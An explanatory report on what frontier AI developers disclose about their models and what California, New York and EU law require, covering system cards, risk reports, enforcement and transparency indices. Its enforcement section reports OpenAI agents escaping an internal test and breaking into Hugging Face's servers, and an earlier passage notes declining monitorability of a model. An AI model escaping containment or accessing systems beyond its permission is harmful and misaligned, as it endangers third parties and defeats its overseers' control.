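# Transparency and disclosure practices of frontier AI developers

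## What do frontier AI developers disclose, and who reads it?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They decide most of what the public learns about those models, including what data the models were trained on, how the company tested them, who uses them, and what has gone wrong. California and the European Union have begun to require some of this information, but the companies were already publishing documents about their models before those laws, and they still choose much of what the documents contain.

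A foundation model is trained on very broad data, and people can adapt it to many uses, from chatbots to tools that write software. During training, an algorithm passes text, images or other data through a network of numbers, called parameters, and gradually adjusts these numbers until the network predicts the data well. Developers then put the model through post-training, which turns it into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some of them. Training compute, the usual measure of the size of a training effort, is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

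An evaluation is a test with a scoring rule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a typical one. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long tasks on how to acquire a dangerous virus and treated any score above 0.80 as notable. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87. From these and other tests, Anthropic concluded that the model may be able to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon. It applied safeguards against this risk, including classifiers that screen conversations in real time.

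### The documents

A model card is a document, usually short, that describes what a model is for, how the developer tested it and what its limits are. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists more than fifty, including one for Gemini 4 Argon dated 13 October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describes such cards as "essential information" and says the company may update them as a model changes.

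A system card is longer and covers the risks of the model as deployed and the safeguards around it. Anthropic's September card reports tests in seven areas, from weapons and cyberattacks to the model's own welfare. It runs to more than 200 pages but describes the training data and process in less than one. OpenAI also puts its detail in the system card. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised to describe its tests in the system card at launch. In that card, it reported that the model's "monitorability", roughly how well overseers can tell what it is doing, had fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol.

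Developers test their models under a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the developer looks for and sets out what it will do if it finds them. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Developers write their own thresholds and can change them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover a model that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic grants that its models may give such actors significant help, but holds that they do not meet the new threshold. Readers therefore need to know which wording applied to interpret a claim that a model is below the threshold.

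In a risk report, a company makes the case for an overall level of danger across all its models. Anthropic (2025) piloted the format on a single model, Claude Opus 4, and now publishes a report every three to six months. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). In it, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which no system card would have covered because system cards come out with a release. The company also admitted that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, connects that gap to a worse rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

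Enforcement reports and threat intelligence reports are about the people who use the models. An enforcement report gives counts of banned accounts, child-safety referrals and government requests for data. Social media platforms have published such counts for years, and Anthropic publishes similar ones in the Transparency Hub on its website. A threat intelligence report describes specific cases of misuse that the company found and stopped. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) lists several from Anthropic's September 2026 edition, including a domestic surveillance system in Mali that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards and work in Yemen on weapons guidance software.

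Companies use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely. Anthropic lists its system cards under the heading "Model cards" on its developer site. Google keeps its model cards brief and puts much of the substance in other documents. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* refers readers to a technical report for more on the model's architecture. One company's "model card" may therefore be much more detailed than another's.

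### From model card to system card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model should come with a model card, then a document of a page or two. They presented the idea at a conference on fairness in January 2019. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. They were concerned that models make more errors for some people than for others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Some systems had no documentation, and buyers could have learned almost nothing about these errors from the documentation that did exist.

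The proposed card therefore centred on test results broken down by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and race. Mitchell and colleagues gave it nine sections, which also covered intended uses, metrics, data and ethical considerations. They took the idea of listing uses to avoid from warning labels on food and toys. Their two worked examples were single-task models, one for detecting smiling faces and one for detecting toxic comments.

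Mitchell and colleagues also left room for secrecy. They conceded in the template that details of training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and wrote that the section on model details should not oblige anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques. Frontier developers now withhold many of these details. Anthropic's September card describes its training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The news article *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed for the previous generation, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

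Other formats developed around the model card. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) groups model cards with IBM's FactSheets (2019), data cards for datasets (2022) and system cards. *Policy Cards* (2025) distinguishes the two main types: model cards describe trained models, and system cards describe deployed ones. This difference matters for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because they have the same weights (trained parameters) and readers could not distinguish them from a description of the trained model alone. They differ only in their safeguards, with one blocking certain work in biology and cybersecurity that the other allows for vetted users.

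*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) examines eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Samadi credits OpenAI's GPT-4 card with helping to establish the system card as a genre. The card gave examples of harm and described fixes, some of which OpenAI openly acknowledged were brittle. For GPT-4o, OpenAI moved to a scorecard and rated the model's overall risk as medium because its highest category score, for persuasion, was medium.

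In its 124-page card for Claude 4, Anthropic explained that it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its report on Muse Spark, Meta separated the risk it found before safeguards from the risk it judged to remain after them.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards to help outsiders decide whether a model suited a purpose, whereas companies mostly use the later system cards to explain why they thought a model was acceptable to release. Samadi judges a system card by whether an outsider can trace the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. By that test a longer card is not necessarily better, and Samadi warns that length can hide things. The ranking of the cards is one scholar's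 judgement, based on a close reading, but in each case the company clearly kept much of the evidence behind its release decision private.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards can change after publication. The company published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and two days later added a changelog of corrections, including corrections to figures that had named the wrong model. Some sections change little from one card to the next. Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful difference between the training section of the November card for the 5.2 models and those of earlier cards in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

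The original nine sections have not survived as a common format. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined documents for five frontier models and 100 cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and counted 947 different section names. Usage information alone appeared under 97 of them. The Hugging Face cards make up most of the sample, so the figure overstates the variation among the big companies. Those companies still differed considerably in emphasis, with xAI concentrating on refusals and resistance to attack, while Meta gave space to environmental footprint and community governance.

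### Disclosure, access and verification

Disclosure means a company states something, access means an outsider can test the model, and verification means an outsider can confirm what the company stated. People often treat disclosure as if it also provided access and verification.

Disclosure does not guarantee access to the models. The Norwegian research institute Simula reviewed the June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when nobody outside Anthropic could use either model, so its reviewers could not check the card against the models themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that a US export-control directive had barred foreign nationals from both models, and that Anthropic had shut them down for every user to comply.

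Access to models also varies by user. With the 5.2 models, Anthropic opened Fable to all users and asked organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos, so the public can test only Fable, the more restricted version. Several of the biology scores in the September card came from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without the safeguards, because the finished model tended to refuse the questions.

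Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the June card. Some headline results depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or settings that the public interface does not offer. Simula saw similar practices in cards from OpenAI and Google, and rated Anthropic above both for what it discloses about comparisons with competitors and about contamination, meaning test questions that leaked into the training data. Simula's complaint is that readers have to take the scores on trust. It studied the reporting and did not test the models, so its findings do not imply that the scores are wrong. Anthropic states in the September card that it ran most of the evaluations in-house.

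The other way to verify a company's disclosures is to look at its records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this for part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had redacted an entire appendix from the public version. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR says it drew on five passages missing from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that rests on nonpublic evidence, but the public must trust it on those points. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to act as a check on the company, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports. The Next Web reported after the August edition that the trust had not asked for one.

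Outsiders can sometimes produce a rival estimate but not settle whether the developer is right. In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did not pose its second autonomy risk, the dramatic acceleration of research by AI. It based this partly on seeing no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress that it could attribute to AI. In early November METR estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz cites that estimate in objecting to Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5.2 below the threshold as well. METR's range includes values below and above two, so it neither confirms nor overturns the company's finding.

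### The readers

Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that a company should choose what to disclose by starting from the decisions its readers have to make. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and Allison-Hope consults for it. Their article promotes the nonprofit's draft recommendations on corporate disclosure. These ties are a reason for caution mainly about their proposal for regular, standardised reporting of the kind companies already do on finance and sustainability. Their account of which readers need what information is easier to accept, and other sources add detail to it.

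Individual users have to decide whether to rely on a model for a given task and what to tell it, and a 200-page card is a poor tool for that. Mitchell and colleagues also had in mind people affected by a model they didn't choose, such as job applicants, who might use a card to seek a remedy.

Business customers choose which model to buy and what controls to put around it. Fontys ICT, an IT school in the Netherlands, had to do this for its students and staff. Its report on the project, *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025), says that providers' system cards "prioritise legal defensibility" over help with such decisions. The school instead wrote its own model cards, covering each model's limits, privacy implications and recommended uses, and showed them to people as they chose a model. One school's experience is thin evidence about customers in general, but it is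 notable that a customer with technical staff found it worthwhile to write its own documentation.

Researchers use disclosures to choose which risks to study and which defences to build, and they benefit from the detail in a long system card. Regulators use them to decide what rules to write and when to enforce them. According to *PASTA* (2026), most regulatory audits of AI systems use documentation as their primary evidence, and existing templates emphasise technical capabilities over legal obligations. If the company wrote the documents and nobody can verify them, such an audit tests little more than whether the company's account is internally consistent.

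Allison-Hope and Wallace doubt that benchmark scores mean much to investors. Investors would rather know where the risks are concentrated in the business, who on the board is responsible for them, and how exposed the company is to problems such as the public backlash against data centres. System cards are organised around a model, so investors have to look for most of this information in financial filings and other corporate reports.

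Rival labs read each other's disclosures. Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to study other developers' model cards when planning their own training, and Anthropic writes its threat intelligence reports partly to help its peers recognise and disrupt similar threats. But this also gives companies a reason to disclose less. Mamirov and colleagues point out that a developer can give away a competitive advantage by documenting its training methods, data sources and architecture in detail, since it can't show the public those details without also showing its competitors.

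## What does the law require developers to publish?

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so American developers' duties to publish come mostly from state law. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Securities law is a newer source of disclosure, relevant once a developer tries to sell shares to the public.

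### California's SB 53

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, has the full statute under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

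Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This definition does not cover the biased classifiers that prompted the first model cards.

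A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must cover ten matters, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

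Under SB 53, the company decides what its framework contains. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". It permits changes like Anthropic's rewording of its threshold for novel weapons if the company publishes and justifies them. But the state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. This gives companies some reason to write vaguely, since a precise promise is easier to break.

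The other main document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer below the revenue threshold has to give only a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report, so companies that already published system cards did not need a new kind of document. The report does not have to describe the model's architecture, training data or energy use.

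SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so a model that a company uses only in-house needs no transparency report. The company instead sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot see them. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public. Legislators removed that requirement late in the process, according to an analysis from the California Legislature, and in the same round of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

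Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The statute does not require them to get an official's approval before redacting.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident, doesn't follow its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The penalty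 clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that doesn't publish its transparency report breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty.

Critics doubted from the start that the state would know when to sue. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves the state to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Outsiders can check whether a company has posted a framework on its website, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the company follows it. SB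 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation, though legislators removed contractors from that protection.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Every provider of a general-purpose model has had four basic duties in the EU since 2 August 2025. AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026* lists them as preparing technical documentation, giving information to businesses that build on the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. Only the summary has to be public. Providers give the technical documentation to regulators on request, chiefly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

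Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can designate smaller models too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals and finds that the EU regime covers more models and a wider range of harms than any US state law. For example, the EU regime covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which SB 53 leaves out.

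The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific steps. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Under the transparency chapter, a signatory fills in a standard documentation form for regulators and business customers, but the Code only encourages it to consider publishing the contents. The safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. It requires a signatory to give the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The signatory must publish summaries of these documents only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

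Californian officials receive a few confidential summaries and incident reports, but otherwise read the same frameworks and transparency reports as everyone else. The EU's AI Office can see much more than the public can, so outsiders may be unable to tell how well European disclosure is working.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, which Meta must still comply with.

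The Commission could not enforce these obligations for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission can also obtain access to a model to evaluate it, a power that SB 53 does not give California. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the powers as a sequence that starts with a request for documents. A provider can be fined just for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

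### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed to amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final text on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the final text adopts California's $500 million revenue threshold and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

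New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and adhere to it, much as California's SB 53 does. The law firm Davis Polk notes that developers must also file disclosures with the state and report safety incidents. The main difference is that the RAISE Act gives a state office general power to write rules, while SB 53 gives no agency such power. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that this office is a new one in the Department of Financial Services. New York could therefore end up with more demanding requirements than California without passing another law, depending on what the office does.

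Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, requires outside evaluation. CSIS found that legislators in California and New York removed similar requirements from drafts of their laws, so developers there need only disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

| Duty | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum sanction |
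|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: safety framework | Public | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53: transparency report | Public | At or before deployment | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| SB 53: summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation |
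| RAISE: safety framework | Public | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| AI Act: summary of training content | Public | When the model goes on the market | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act: technical documentation | AI Office | On request | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Code of Practice: report on a model's systemic risks | AI Office | Normally by market launch | None in the Code; AI Act fines for breach of the underlying duty |

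### Enforcement and amendment

The first big test of SB 53 came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. State officials concluded that the attack did not meet the law's threshold for a reportable incident, but Attorney General Rob Bonta still opened a formal investigation. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, and his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Reports of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers had surfaced shortly before, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

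In mid-November California sued OpenAI, calling it a public nuisance and accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but California could bring nuisance and deception claims long before SB 53 existed. If the state won on those older grounds, that would be weak evidence that SB 53 works.

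The attack also revived the argument over audits. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill but have called for a stronger SB 53 since the attack, Mission Local reports. The Assure Act, a new bill that has not become law, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend California's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Separately, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions that decide which companies SB 53 covers.

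*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It also recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, so the study is not an entirely outside view. Still, its defence of the law depends on the state being able to verify what companies report, and critics say that ability is missing.

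### Federal attempts to override state law

By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. Congress has not passed such a law. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws.

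An executive order cannot pre-empt state law on its own, as Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* points out. The law firm Baker Botts describes a multi-step process in which the Commerce Department must first identify a state law and refer it to the task force. Commerce was due to publish its list of onerous laws by 11 March 2026. It had not done so when Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, after the Justice Department intervened in that case on 24 April.

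The order named only one state AI law, Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). That law covers algorithms for decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring, and the Justice Department argues that it forces models to produce false results. Manatt expected the task force to use a similar free-speech argument against SB 53. That argument fits SB 53 poorly because SB 53 does not regulate model outputs. A challenger would have a stronger case arguing that California is compelling companies to speak about their own risks.

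A bipartisan draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The Senate draft could therefore leave developers with heavier obligations than they have now.

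As of December 2026, SB 53 remains in force and RAISE is still due to start on 1 January. In late September, News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's dangers before the midterms. Democrats then won both chambers and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is now possible.

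### Securities filings

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The main part is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement contained a material misstatement or left out a needed material fact. They do not have to prove the company meant to mislead them. Directors and underwriters are liable too, unless they show they investigated with reasonable care.

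Investors can sometimes also sue over a false statement in a blog post under the general rule against securities fraud, but they have to prove that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly. A false statement in a prospectus therefore carries much more legal risk for a company than the same statement on its website. SB 53 is also more lenient than the prospectus rules, since it excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it caps the penalty.

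Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's public disclosure requirements oblige a company to publish such figures, although they are directly relevant to how much AI is speeding up AI research.

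Liability gives Anthropic a strong reason to get the numbers right, but it does not make them good measures of progress. METR's estimate of the speed-up inside the company, about 1.9 times, is far below 45, but the two figures can both be right because engineers can produce much more code without making discoveries at the same rate. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to a reasonable investor, so a worrying safety test result may not need to be disclosed unless it threatens the business.

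## How do transparency indices score developers?

Several groups have tried to measure which companies publish more than the law requires, and what the industry as a whole leaves out, by checking companies against a fixed list of questions. The best-known index is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which researchers at Stanford and other universities launched in October 2023. It gives each company a score out of 100.

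### How the FMTI works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its architecture, capabilities, risks and release. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, how the company enforces its rules, and whether it protects whistleblowers.

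In April 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to write a report answering all 100 questions about their flagship model. Only seven did. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. The researchers then wrote reports for six companies they thought too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, using only what those companies had published. An AI agent searched the same sources. On average, it found relevant material the researchers had missed on 13 questions per company, and missed material they had found on eight. It also returned a lot of irrelevant material, so the researchers reviewed its findings and decided every score themselves.

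Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and had a week to send a first response. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points.

Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what earns the point, and a sample answer. Under the notes for the web crawling indicator, a company must name its crawler and explain how website owners can opt out, including whether the crawler obeys robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages not to visit. The sample answer names a crawler and links to its opt-out instructions. Google's answer, in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, also names its crawler, Googlebot, and points to a setting that lets publishers keep their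 pages out of training for future Gemini models.

The indicator on training hardware shows how the researchers turn a definition into a score. It requires developers to disclose the type and amount of the main hardware used to build the model. In 2024 Meta reported 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which gave both. In 2025 it reported that Llama 4 was trained on H100 chips for a total of 7.38 million hours of chip time, but it lost the point because it didn't give the number of chips. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells models to businesses, kept its point by reporting about 1,500 processors, split roughly 60:40 between Nvidia and Google. Because the indicator is scored yes or no, it doesn't reflect that Meta's 2025 answer is arguably more useful. A reader can estimate training compute from chip-hours and the chip's speed, but not from a chip count alone.

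### The 2025 scores

| Company | Model | Score | Change since 2024 | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | −2 | Company |
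| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | New in 2025 | Researchers |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | New in 2025 | Researchers |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | New in 2025 | Researchers |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | New in 2025 | Researchers |

The mean score was 40.69. The companies fall into three clusters. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, the next seven averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history.

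The companies whose models worry regulators most, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, averaged only 33, and none of them was in the top three. IBM put the total cost of a Granite model at about $10 million, and a company that spends far more than that probably has more secrets to protect. Wan and colleagues suggest another explanation: the top three sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build on it and so want to know more before they buy. This can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon, which they also class as a business seller, scored only 39.

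Companies satisfied about 27% of the upstream indicators on average, compared with nearly half of the other indicators. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 upstream points because they reveal little about training data and compute. Anthropic and OpenAI disclose much the same things. Anthropic satisfied every indicator that OpenAI did except two, which cover rewards for reporting flaws and the deletion of users' data.

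The December 2025 edition is still the latest, although some pages present its scores as new. For example, FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) places the fall to 40 points in 2026. The confusion probably arises partly because Stanford HAI's separate annual survey of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), repeats the finding that transparency declined in 2025. It probably also arises because a journal published the FMTI paper in 2026, so citations to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) refer to the same scores. The December 2025 scores predate SB 53 and the EU's enforcement powers. Wan and colleagues expected the EU's mandatory summaries of training content to raise later scores, and the next edition will be the first chance to check.

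### Did transparency really fall?

The mean score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The researchers announced the 2025 result under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025), with a caveat that the criteria had changed. The set of companies had also changed, which accounts for most of the fall in the mean.

Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Seven of them scored lower in 2025, while IBM and Writer scored much higher. The published changes imply that the mean for these nine fell by only five or six points, compared with 17 points for the overall mean. The rest of the fall came from changes in which companies were included. The published means imply that the five companies that dropped out had averaged somewhere above 60 in 2024, while the four newcomers averaged 21.5.

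Even the smaller figure comes from comparing answers to different questions. The researchers kept nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, reworked 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Some became stricter, such as the one on capabilities. In 2024 a company could earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Other indicators became easier to meet. A company now needs to name only its five largest sources of each kind of data, and can earn some points by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the company that has it. With so many changes, the drops of two points at Amazon, five at Anthropic and six at Google are weak evidence that those companies disclosed less.

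Mistral's fall of 37 points is also hard to interpret. Its flagship changed from a model whose weights anyone could download to a closed one, which is a loss of openness. But Mistral also wrote its own report in 2024 and not in 2025, so the fall may partly reflect the lack of a company report.

The best evidence of a decline is that companies stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, its training compute and its energy use. Meta described prohibited behaviours in a technical report on Llama 2, but published no technical report on Llama 4. Wan and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the decline, so the cases don't show how common such withdrawals were. But new questions in the index can't explain these withdrawals.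 Meta and OpenAI probably did become less transparent, but the evidence for a large fall across the industry is much weaker.

### Why another index puts xAI near 80%

The AI Transparency Atlas, by Mamirov and colleagues, scores xAI, Anthropic and Meta at about 80% each, whereas the FMTI scores them at 14, 46 and 31, respectively.

Much of the gap comes from how the indices weight each topic. The Atlas assigns 45% of its score to safety, with 25% for tests of behaviour such as deception, hallucination and resistance to jailbreaks, and 20% for critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. Training data gets 15%, and hardware, software and energy together get only 5%. A company that discloses nothing about its hardware or energy loses at most three points. In the FMTI, nine indicators cover compute and its environmental effects, and another 20 cover data. The FMTI also has many indicators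 on use and impact, which have almost no counterpart in the Atlas.

These weights favor xAI because its Grok 4.1 model card concentrates on safety topics such as resistance to attack and dangerous knowledge. The FMTI scored an earlier model, Grok 3, and gave xAI no points for disclosing that model's risks or the safeguards trained into it. Part of the gap between xAI's scores on the two indices may therefore reflect a real improvement in what it publishes, but the indices are too different to tell how much.

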